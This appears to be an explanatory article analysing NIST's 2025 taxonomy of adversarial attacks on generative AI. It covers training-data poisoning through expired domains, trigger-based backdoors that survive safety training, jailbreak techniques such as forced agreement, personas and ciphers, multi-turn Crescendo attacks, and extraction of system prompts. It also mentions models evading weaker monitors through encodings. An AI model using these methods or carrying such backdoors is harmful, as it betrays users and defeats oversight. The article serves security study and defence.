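# How NIST AI 100-2 E2025 classifies attacks on generative AI systems

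## What the report is, how it sorts attacks, and who uses it

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems, especially those that exploit how the systems learn from data. The term also refers to the attacks themselves. An attacker can change what a system learns by slipping altered examples into its training data, or cause an image classifier to misread a road sign by putting a few black and white stickers on the sign. Systems that produce text or images can be attacked in new ways because they take instructions in plain language and cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's.

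NIST AI 100-2 E2025 is a reference report on attacks on AI systems, published in March 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops standards and measurement methods. It names and classifies each kind of attack and reviews the known defences. It is the current edition and replaces the 2023 edition, which was published in January 2024. Half of the classification covers predictive AI (PredAI), systems that classify or predict, such as image classifiers and spam filters, and half covers generative AI (GenAI), systems that produce text, images or other content. The GenAI half changed more between the two editions.

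### Authorship, status and scope

Six people wrote the 2025 edition: Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Anderson also wrote the 2023 edition, when Fordyce and Anderson worked for Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

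Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) based *Adversarial Machine Learning* on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. The report is voluntary guidance and, according to a footnote, creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. Its lead author calls it "a foundational standard" in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides for a spring forum, but it is a standard only in the sense that others may choose to adopt its vocabulary.

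The report excludes attacks on the platform a model runs on, which it assigns to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. It also excludes failures with no attacker behind them, such as plain inaccuracy. In his slides, Vassilev calls these "inherent" risks, in contrast to adversarial ones, and refers readers to other NIST guidance for them. AML attacks on GenAI can be hard to separate from ordinary cyberattacks, because a model is often part of a larger program and a successful attack on the model can end in a conventional breach, for example when the program runs an attacker's database commands. Whether an attack is in scope depends on its method, which must exploit the statistical, data-based side of the system.

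The list of attacks is also incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024, but cite fewer than 500 works. They describe their terms as a starting point and do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

### The five dimensions

NIST AI 100-2 E2025 classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

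The report divides systems into predictive AI (PredAI) and generative AI (GenAI). The division depends more on what a system does than on how it works, because people also use generative models for predictive tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. Each type has its own list of attacker capabilities, and GenAI has one additional attacker goal.

The life cycle of a GenAI model has two stages, training and deployment. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data, much of it scraped from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on smaller, selected datasets to suit it to a task or to curb harmful outputs. Different organisations may pre-train the model, fine-tune it, and build the application that the public uses. A weakness in the original model can therefore affect many products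 whose makers had no part in training it.

After deployment, attackers' openings come mostly from how developers assemble the text that a large language model (LLM) receives. Many applications begin with a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the user's input and intends to carry more authority. For example, a developer might instruct the model to act as a helpful financial assistant and be concise. Many also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a user asks the financial assistant about a company's operating cash flow, the system searches a store of documents for the company's results and gives them to the model with the question. An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly, acts on the outputs with tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results into the next prompt.

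In all of these arrangements, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this shared channel and compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

An attacker's goal, in this scheme, is the property of the system that the attack violates. The definitions of the four GenAI goals are as follows:

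- An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions.
- An integrity violation forces the system to perform badly at its intended job and to produce output that serves the attacker.
- A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted or proprietary information. This can be training data, details of the model itself, or material the model can reach, such as the documents in a RAG system. The AML literature says "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies would more often say "confidentiality".
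- Misuse enablement gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use, such as safety training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests.

Misuse enablement differs from the other categories. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs the system to be available and to work well, and the person harmed may have no connection with it. The definition also depends entirely on the restrictions the system's owner sets. Vassilev and colleagues do not specify which uses are harmful, because restrictions vary between models while the techniques for defeating them are often the same. The same request can therefore be an attack on one company's model and ordinary use of another's. Because the restrictions must be technical, a user who only breaks the terms of service seems to fall outside the category.

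The capabilities describe what the attacker controls. Training data control is the ability to insert or modify some of the training examples. Model control is the ability to change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. An attacker can get it through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer has released the parameters. Query access is the ability to send the model inputs and receive its outputs. Some services give users more access than others by letting them adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities behind each word. Resource control is the ability to alter documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while running.

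A diagram in the report joins goals to capabilities. Each goal is a circle, the capabilities form its outer ring, and the attack types hang from the capabilities they require. Some of the names need a gloss. Data poisoning works through the training data and model poisoning through control of the model. Either can be targeted, so that it changes the output for a few chosen inputs, or can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or pattern sets off. Fine-tuning circumvention is further training that removes a model's refusals. Model extraction uses queries to work out a model's architecture or parameters. In table form, the diagram comes to this:

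| Goal | Training data control | Model control | Query access | Resource control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning | (none) | Direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Data poisoning (targeted, backdoor) | Model poisoning (targeted, backdoor) | Direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Privacy | Data poisoning (backdoor) | Model poisoning (backdoor) | Direct prompting attack (prompt extraction, training data extraction); model extraction | Indirect prompt injection (leaking data from user interaction) |
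| Misuse | Data poisoning (backdoor) | Fine-tuning circumvention | Direct prompting attack (jailbreaking) | Indirect prompt injection |

The entries within each column are nearly the same, so an analyst who knows what the attacker controls can almost name the attack without knowing the attacker's goal. This may be why the report's GenAI chapter is organized by type of attack (supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks, and indirect prompt injection), with the goals covered under each type. Supply-chain attacks have no circle of their own. In Cisco's blog post on the new edition, Anderson and Fordyce explain that such attacks "are not a violation specific to a model".

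The diagram also omits the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as any other user, which makes black-box attacks the most practical kind. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for instance, know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues explain these categories at length for PredAI but in a single paragraph in the GenAI chapter.

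### The index of identifiers

The 2025 edition opens with an index that assigns codes to attackers' goals and attack types so that people can cite an attack exactly. NISTAML.01 stands for availability violations, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse. Supply-chain attacks have their own code at the same level, .05, although they are not a goal. A further digit identifies the specific attack, so indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. NIST said in its release bulletin that the index would promote "efficient and consistent communication", and Vassilev also expects it to help companies build products that check compliance.

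The codes need to be reliable for that kind of use, but in several places they are not. In the report's text, .016 marks availability attacks through indirect prompt injection, and .017 marks one technique for them, time-consuming background tasks. The index lists neither code, so a product built from the index alone would omit both. The index files .037, "Training Data Attacks", under privacy, but the paragraph with that code is about data poisoning and model poisoning. Under misuse, the index lists only prompt injection (.018), while the diagram shows attacks for all four capabilities. Fine-tuning circumvention has no code anywhere. Model extraction has a code, .031, but only in the PredAI half, even though the GenAI chapter discusses the attack and the diagram includes it.

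NIST has acknowledged one error in the report. In a notice posted on the report's publication page on 3 June 2025, it said the error was on page x and would be addressed in a future update or revision, but did not describe it. Page x is the first page of the index and holds the PredAI codes and the GenAI availability codes. The error could therefore be the missing .016 and .017, since both concern availability. It cannot be .037 or the short misuse list, which are on page xi.

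The fullest criticism of the scheme comes from the Japan AI Safety Institute. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) praise the literature review but object that the taxonomy is complex and repetitive. They argue that indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) are identical attacks seen from different objectives, and that model poisoning has three codes (.011, .026 and .051). They are right about the overlap, though "identical" is a little strong because .027 marks the part of the indirect prompt injection section that deals with integrity. Some overlap is unavoidable in any scheme that sorts by goal, because one technique can serve several goals. The inconsistency is harder to defend, since model poisoning gets a new code when the goal or the setting changes, while .018 appears under all four GenAI goals.

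Kiribuchi and colleagues sort by technique instead and arrive at eleven attack types. This scheme is easier to learn, but its single category of prompt injection covers six NIST codes, including both .018 and .015, so it doesn't separate the user who attacks a system from the outsider who plants text for it to read. They also list "adversarial fine-tuning" as an attack missing from the NIST report. The report does describe fine-tuning circumvention, which looks like the same attack or a closely related one, but it has no code in the index, so a reader who works from the codes will not find it.

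### Changes since the 2023 edition

The largest change to the scheme is to the fourth GenAI goal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) called it "abuse" and gave it a subsection under indirect prompt injection. An abuse violation meant that an attacker repurposed a system's intended use for their own ends. The 2025 glossary replaces this with misuse enablement, "a circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner".

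The old and new definitions differ in what they cover. A hijacked chatbot that sends its users to a fraudulent website fits the old definition well, but it need not involve any restriction on use, and the 2025 edition treats such cases largely as integrity violations. The category now mainly covers users who defeat the owner's safeguards, such as by talking a model out of its refusals, rather than outsiders who turn a system against its users. The older idea still appears in the Cisco post, where Anderson and Fordyce describe misuse as attacks that "repurpose the capabilities" of generative AI, and in the keywords of the 2025 edition, which include "abuse" although the scheme no longer has a category of that name.

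The 2025 edition replaced source code control with model control in its list of attacker capabilities for GenAI. The new term suits a market in which many developers publish their models' parameters or sell fine-tuning as a service, because an attacker can then change a model without touching its training code. The edition also renamed the direct prompt injection class and dropped a section on deserialization attacks, in which loading a model file runs hidden code.

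Besides the index, the GenAI chapter gained short sections on agents and benchmarks. According to the agents section, an agent has the weaknesses of the model inside it, and these can do more damage because the agent can run code or send data out. The section also describes security research on agents as early-stage. The benchmarks section lists public test sets and tools, such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection against agents.

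### Uptake, criticism and updates

NIST cites the report in its own later work. NIST (2026) listed it among the agency's AI security projects in slides for a January 2026 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, a draft guide that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Another NIST presentation on the Profile lists it as the agency's project on adversarial machine learning. These listings are weak evidence that anyone uses the report's categories, and the workshop gave some reason to doubt that people do. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues list the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes in their summary of the discussion, although NIST had published one ten months earlier. At the same workshop, NIST reported on its control overlays, which apply its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

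Kiribuchi and colleagues use the report more clearly, matching each of their eleven attack types to NISTAML codes. They needed a separate table for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE, because ATLAS has its own identifiers, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. Anyone who works with both has to convert between the two sets of identifiers. Vassilev reports collaboration on agent security with OWASP, a body best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The report's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), correctly gives all five dimensions but omits misuse from the attacker's goals.

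Cisco, which employs two of the NIST report's authors, has since published a competing framework. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) write that the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the problem. They rate the NIST taxonomy "partial" on six of seven criteria, including supply chain and multi-agent systems, and give their own framework full marks on all seven. Cisco has an interest in these ratings, and they don't fully match the text. NIST gets its one full mark for life-cycle scope, but in an appendix Chang, Saade and colleagues criticise the taxonomy for its weaker focus on life-cycle management. Their criticism that the taxonomy is hard to put into operation is better founded, because the NIST report describes attacks and defences but gives a security team no procedure for testing a system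 or responding to an incident.

Other readers seem to be thinking of the report's PredAI half. *InjectLab* (2025), a framework for attacks on deployed language models, credits NIST with a "foundational vocabulary" for threats such as evasion and poisoning, and presents prompt injection and system prompt leaks as what it adds. The 2025 edition of the NIST report covers both of these attacks.

Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) confuses prompting attacks with data poisoning when it says that direct and indirect prompting attacks insert harmful data into a model's "learning pool" and may corrupt its future output. A prompting attack happens after training, through the text the model is processing, and does not change the model's parameters. Checking the training data therefore does not stop a malicious prompt. In the same article, Vassilev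 said that attacks currently exceed the available defences in number and power, and that organisations should set a "risk budget" and plan for recovery from a breach.

NIST's release page also differs from the report in how it sorts GenAI attacks. It lists evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse, while the report's introduction lists poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. On the same page, NIST promises yearly updates, and Vassilev's slides include a line for an edition marked "e202X". The second edition came out fourteen months after the first. As of December 2026, more than twenty months after the second, NIST's publication page listed no later edition, and the correction to page x was still outstanding.

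## Supply-chain attacks, and what carries over from predictive AI

The GenAI half of the taxonomy borrows much from the PredAI half, which has an older body of research behind it. Attacks on predictive systems come in three classes. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model misclassifies it, as with the stickers on a road sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training. In a privacy attack, the attacker usually queries the model to learn about its training data or parameters. The two halves compare as follows:

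| | PredAI | GenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same three, plus misuse enablement |
| Capabilities in both | Training data control, model control, query access | Training data control, model control, query access |
| Capabilities in one only | Testing data control, label limit, source code control | Resource control |
| Main attack classes | Evasion, poisoning, privacy | Supply-chain, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |

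Testing data control is the ability to alter the inputs that a deployed model classifies. Label limit, although listed as a capability, is a restriction: the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, an attacker may submit files to a malware database and have them labeled by antivirus software.

Data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction all carry over from predictive AI to GenAI. Evasion does not carry over by name, probably because it presupposes a correct label for the model to miss, and an open-ended answer has no such label. Direct prompting attacks still use the optimization methods that researchers developed for evasion.

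In the PredAI half, Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker must plant the trigger in the training examples and again in the input. The GenAI diagram drops this useful distinction and links backdoor poisoning only to control of the training data or the model. But someone still has to give the finished model the trigger, by typing it or by planting it in a document that the model reads.

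### Why supply chains matter more for GenAI

NIST's section on predictive AI describes poisoning as hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. Its documented cases all involve systems that kept learning from the public after release. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after hostile users had targeted it for less than a day, and spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

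Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, gave attackers another way to attack AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Text on that scale comes from many sources, and usually no single organisation controls all of it. Few organisations can train such a model, so the rest start from someone else's model and inherit its weaknesses.

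### Data poisoning through expired domains

The NIST report's example of data poisoning comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, in which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten large image datasets. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both works. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, publishers of such datasets often release only a list of web addresses, with a caption or name for each image, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains later expire because their owners stop paying for them.

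An attacker can check the public list for expired domains, buy the ones that account for the most images per dollar, and put new images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the attacker's images with the original captions, and the attacker does not need to know who will download it or when.

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different things at the same address. They calculated that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset, and that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images. In the talk abstract *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini reports buying such domains and gaining control of 0.01% of each dataset. Some earlier poisoning attacks needed no more than 0.01%, although their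 designers assumed the attacker could also rewrite the captions.

Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but periodic snapshots of the site capture articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is captured gets the edit into a permanent copy, even if editors later revert it.

### How much poison an attacker needs

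Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning may require only "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". In his slides, Vassilev puts the figure at about 0.001%. Seven months after the NIST report came out, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the amount of poisoned data an attack needs shouldn't be measured as a percentage of the dataset. One of the researchers, Xander Davies, also co-wrote the NIST report.

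For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

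Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise behave normally. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

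The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

For the largest model, Vassilev's 0.001% would be roughly 1,500 documents of the same average length, about six times as many as the attack needed. For a training set of 11 trillion tokens, it would be about 65,000. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would still be enough at that size. But if the number stays roughly constant, a percentage greatly overstates how many documents an attacker needs. It also wrongly suggests that a larger dataset protects the model, when a constant number suggests that it helps the attacker, who has more places to hide the same few documents. The phrase in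 the NIST report is not false, but a count would be better in a future edition.

The largest model in the experiment was small compared with commercial systems, and Anthropic describes the attacks in its summary as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers put the poisoned data into their own training set, so they did not test whether it would get past a developer's filters. They also did not put the models through realistic safety training.

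### Placing the experiment in the scheme

The attack is mostly easy to classify. It targets a GenAI system during training, and the attacker controls some of the training data and needs to know almost nothing about the model.

The goal is harder to classify, and an analyst could defend any of three codes. Souly and colleagues call the attack "denial-of-service", which suggests an availability breakdown, and the GenAI index lists data poisoning (.013) under that goal. But the method is a backdoor, and the index lists backdoor poisoning (.023) only under integrity and privacy. Targeted poisoning (.024) is also a candidate, because the GenAI chapter illustrates it with a model whose output degenerates when a query contains a trigger phrase. By the PredAI definitions, that example is a backdoor because it depends on a trigger.

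The missing trigger step also matters for availability breakdowns. An attacker who types the trigger disrupts only their own session, which does not count as one. To harm other users, the attacker must get the trigger into their prompts or into documents the model reads for them, and planting it in documents requires resource control.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This attack is misuse enablement through a backdoor, a combination that appears in the diagram but has no entry in the index.

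### Model poisoning and backdoors that persist

In the PredAI half, model poisoning mostly concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server, and a dishonest participant can send a harmful one. In the GenAI half, the attacker is usually a supplier who offers other companies a ready-made model with a backdoor for them to build on.

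This works only if the backdoor survives any training the customer adds. Vassilev and colleagues say it can, citing a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues for the case of safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of that study, Hubinger's team fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor, and both survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

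Souly and colleagues got a different result in a small test. They trained Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to switch from English to German when given a trigger. They then trained it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

The two results are compatible. Hubinger's team used larger models and a fuller training process, and they inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning, whereas the Pythia backdoor came from poisoned pre-training data. The difference also matches the distinction between model poisoning and data poisoning. A malicious supplier controls the training and can keep testing a backdoor until it survives, while someone who poisons web pages gets one attempt and cannot see what the developer does next. The evidence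 that backdoors persist is therefore stronger for model poisoning, and the NIST report's general warning that poisoning "can persist through safety training" needs that qualification.

### A route listed among goals

Buying an expired domain to corrupt a dataset is clearly a supply-chain attack, and the GenAI chapter treats it as one. In the index, however, the supply-chain heading (.05) contains only model poisoning (.051), while data poisoning appears under the attacker's goals. A reader who uses the codes to list supply-chain risks will therefore miss data poisoning through malicious websites.

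The categories overlap by design because "supply chain" is a route, and every attack that takes it also has a goal. A separate field for the route would solve this. Keeping the heading could help the people who vet suppliers and check downloads, who are often not the people who defend the running application, but they need a complete list of their own and this one has a single entry.

### Malicious code in model files

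The 2023 edition began its supply-chain section with deserialization attacks, which use code hidden in model files. The 2025 edition dropped them, but Vassilev still presented the risk in spring 2025, under the name "model delivery attacks". His slides list five file formats, including those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, and cite two published vulnerabilities.

The narrower scope follows from the report's rule that an AML attack must exploit the statistical, data-based side of a system. A malicious model file does not meet that rule, because it would work just as well if the model inside were useless, and ordinary security tools can look for it. The 2023 edition already left attacks on the underlying platform to other taxonomies, so deserialization was arguably out of place there too.

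However, a company that downloads a model faces both dangers in the same file from the same supplier. The 2025 edition also applies its rule inconsistently. Its PredAI half still attributes supply-chain model poisoning to suppliers who insert "malicious code" and lists source code control as an attacker capability. The GenAI chapter still recommends scanning model files for vulnerabilities, although it no longer lists the threat that scanning addresses. The exclusion makes sense as classification, but it leaves a gap for anyone who uses the chapter as a checklist, which one sentence naming the risk would have closed.

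### Mitigations and their limits

Cryptographic hashes are the most direct defence against the expired-domain attack. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The publisher records one for each image, and the user's software rejects any download that does not match. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted these checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image, and they cannot catch poison that was already present when the publisher recorded the hashes. They therefore do not protect against a vandalised Wikipedia snapshot, for which Carlini and colleagues suggest taking articles in random order or delaying new edits until moderators have had time to revert them. A hash on a supplied model shows only that the file is the one the supplier released, so it does not protect against a malicious supplier.

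Data filtering tries to remove poisoned examples before training. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding them in a large corpus may be very difficult, and note in the PredAI half that filters work best when the poison makes up a large share of the data. Under the near-constant result, the share an attack needs shrinks as datasets grow, which makes filtering less effective. A filter might well catch documents full of random tokens, but subtly insecure code would be much harder to spot.

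Searching a finished model for backdoors is harder still. Vassilev's slides describe a model's parameters as "meaningless to scan", since nobody can tell from the numbers alone how the model will behave, yet a later slide advises users to scan downloaded models. That advice makes sense for hidden code in the file but not for a backdoor in the parameters. For backdoors, the NIST report points to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, and to detecting triggers in inputs while the model is in use. Most of the older methods in the PredAI half suit image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that no test could detect, which nobody has yet shown to be practical.

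The remaining approach, which does not depend on detecting an attack, is to treat the supplied model as untrusted and design the application so that a bad output does little damage, for instance by not letting the model run commands unchecked. A poisoned model could still persuade people to do harmful things. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that software engineers who rely too heavily on AI coding assistants may write less secure code, and a backdoored assistant could exploit that reliance.

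## Direct prompting attacks and jailbreaks

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the primary user of the finished system and attacks it through ordinary queries, so anyone with an account can try. A supply-chain attacker instead interferes with a model before its release.

The 2025 edition defines two narrower terms within this class. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. A direct prompt injection is one that exploits the way the user's input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, usually the developer's system prompt. One attack can be both, because the first term describes the attacker's purpose and the second describes the mechanism. Getting a model with no system prompt to answer a request it had refused is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection.

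In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues called all direct prompting attacks "direct prompt injection" and treated a jailbreak as an injection whose purpose was abuse. The term therefore applied even when a user prompted a bare model, which has no trusted prompt to inject text into. The 2025 edition corrects this, but its section on mitigations still uses "direct prompt injection" for the whole class, and its index labels code .018 "Prompt Injection" although the text applies that code to all direct prompting attacks.

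### Three requests to a financial assistant

Take NIST's example of a financial assistant, and suppose that its developer has told it to keep the system prompt private and has given it a tool for looking up company results in a database. A hostile user might then try to obtain three things:

| What the user wants | Goal | Jailbreak? | Direct prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing email, which safety training taught the model to refuse | Misuse enablement | Yes | Depends on the definition |
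| The hidden system prompt | Privacy compromise | No | Yes |
| A database command that falsifies the records | Integrity violation | No | Yes |

NIST AI 100-2 defines injection in two ways, and the phishing request meets only one of the definitions. The glossary requires the attacker to exploit the way user text is joined to a more trusted prompt. This attacker doesn't, because the same trick would work on the model without a system prompt. The body of the GenAI chapter requires only that the user's instructions be appended to more trusted ones, as everything typed to the assistant is. The glossary's definition is more useful, because the other makes every attack on an application with a system prompt an injection. If the system prompt were the only thing forbidding phishing emails, and the user's text overrode it, the attack would be both a jailbreak and an injection under either definition.

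The report's diagram places jailbreaking only under misuse, and the text lists theft of the system prompt as a separate aim. However, the glossary's definition of "jailbreak", read literally, could also cover stealing the system prompt, because the developer has restricted what the model may reveal.

The 2023 edition listed only abuse and privacy as goals of direct attacks. The 2025 edition adds integrity, with the example of an agent that runs an attacker's SQL queries. A query that deleted records would also deprive other users of the service, which is an availability breakdown. The diagram and the index include availability breakdown under direct prompting, but the section's own list of goals does not.

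### How the attacks work

Vassilev and colleagues group the techniques into three families. They write mainly about misuse, but many of the techniques serve other goals too.

Optimization-based attacks use automated search to find the wording of a prompt. The attacker picks a measurable target, such as a reply that begins with "Sure", and a program repeatedly alters the prompt to bring the model closer to it. A reply that starts by agreeing tends to go on agreeing, because a language model writes one token at a time and conditions each on what came before. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to the prompt will help most, as in evasion attacks on predictive systems. Other attackers can try random changes or run the search on a substitute model.

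Some searches produce a universal trigger, a string that works with almost any request. It exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, unlike the trigger phrases that attackers plant through poisoning. Universal triggers can also transfer between models, so an attacker can develop one on an open model and use it against a closed one.

Manual attacks rely on two weaknesses, the first of which is competing objectives. Training gives a model several objectives, including following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and the attacker writes a prompt that makes them conflict. The attacker may tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing, forbid common refusal phrases, or assign a persona that conflicts with the model's rules. Demanding an unprofessional style can also work, because models usually word their refusals professionally.

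The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model may understand a request in a simple cipher, an altered spelling or a less common language without having learned to refuse it. The 2023 edition explained some of these attacks differently, suggesting that the disguise confused the model or that the model might not fully understand the text. The new explanation is better, since a model that could not understand the request could not usefully answer it. It may also explain why greater capability does not protect a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that a capable model may converse with an attacker in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

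Automated red teaming uses three models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores how harmful the answer is. The attacker model then revises the prompt. This loop requires no human and no access to the target's parameters. If the judge is good enough, its scores can also be used as a reward to train the attacker model.

Attacks can also run over several turns. Crescendo, first a manual technique and later automated, starts with seemingly harmless messages and works towards a request the model would have refused at the outset. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% over several turns, and against GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%. A low success rate for single prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in a long conversation.

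### Extracting data, prompts and model details

Models memorise some of their training data, and users can sometimes extract it. In the first practical demonstration of this on generative language models, researchers planted artificial, easily recognised examples called canaries in the training data and measured how strongly the model had memorised them. Later researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, many openings and tested which of its continuations came from the training set. If an attacker supplies the exact words that preceded someone's personal details in the training data, the model may complete the passage with an email address or phone number.

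Extraction works better when the attacker already knows more. One team recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving the model a single sentence and letting it continue. Larger models, which can memorise more, are also more likely to reproduce text exactly.

Private information in the model's current context can be easier to get, because the user may only have to ask for it. In a RAG system, a user who should see only a summary may get whole database rows or PDF passages this way. Vassilev and colleagues report that models can reveal information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attribute it to the wrong person.

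The same approach works on system prompts, which companies may regard as trade secrets. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that a small set of fixed queries had recovered more than 60% of prompts across all pairs of models and datasets. The 2025 edition limits this claim to "certain" pairs, which it does not name, and likewise limits the 8% figure to "certain models". The 2025 wording is the better one to cite, because the old wording made 60% sound like a minimum for any model.

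The section also covers PromptStealer, which uses a captioning model to reconstruct the prompt behind an AI-generated image. It fits poorly under direct prompting, because an attacker who has the image does not need to query the system that made it.

Researchers used a model extraction attack on commercial language models to work out the width of the models' internal representations and recover one layer of parameters, apart from differences that don't affect the output. These details are a small part of a model, but the developers had kept them secret. NIST's text discusses model extraction under direct prompting, although its diagram lists it separately.

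### The dispute over terms

NIST's definitions are one position in a longer debate. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Simon Willison (2025) says he named prompt injection in 2022 and argues that it differs from jailbreaking. In a March 2024 post, he defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that requires untrusted text to be joined to a trusted prompt. He includes that requirement because he named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection.

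OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. But it recommends different remedies for the two, with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling to reduce prompt injection, and continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms to prevent jailbreaks. OWASP therefore disagrees with Willison more about terminology than about remedies.

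Using separate terms for jailbreaks and prompt injection helps defenders buy and test the right protection. Willison warns against relying on a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector might block a disguised request for a weapon recipe but allow an instruction to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger, because that instruction looks harmless in itself. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the application can do.

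A single term suits a developer who has to stop all hostile input and gains little from diagnosing each attempt. It also reflects an overlap between prompt injection and jailbreaking, which Willison acknowledges. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection can jailbreak those products, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat defences against injection.

Willison's other reason for the distinction is less convincing now. In 2024, he thought that jailbreaks mostly led to embarrassing screenshots, and that the worst case, real help with a crime, was theoretical. But jailbreaks matter more when models can give more harmful help, and UK AISI has since found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet.

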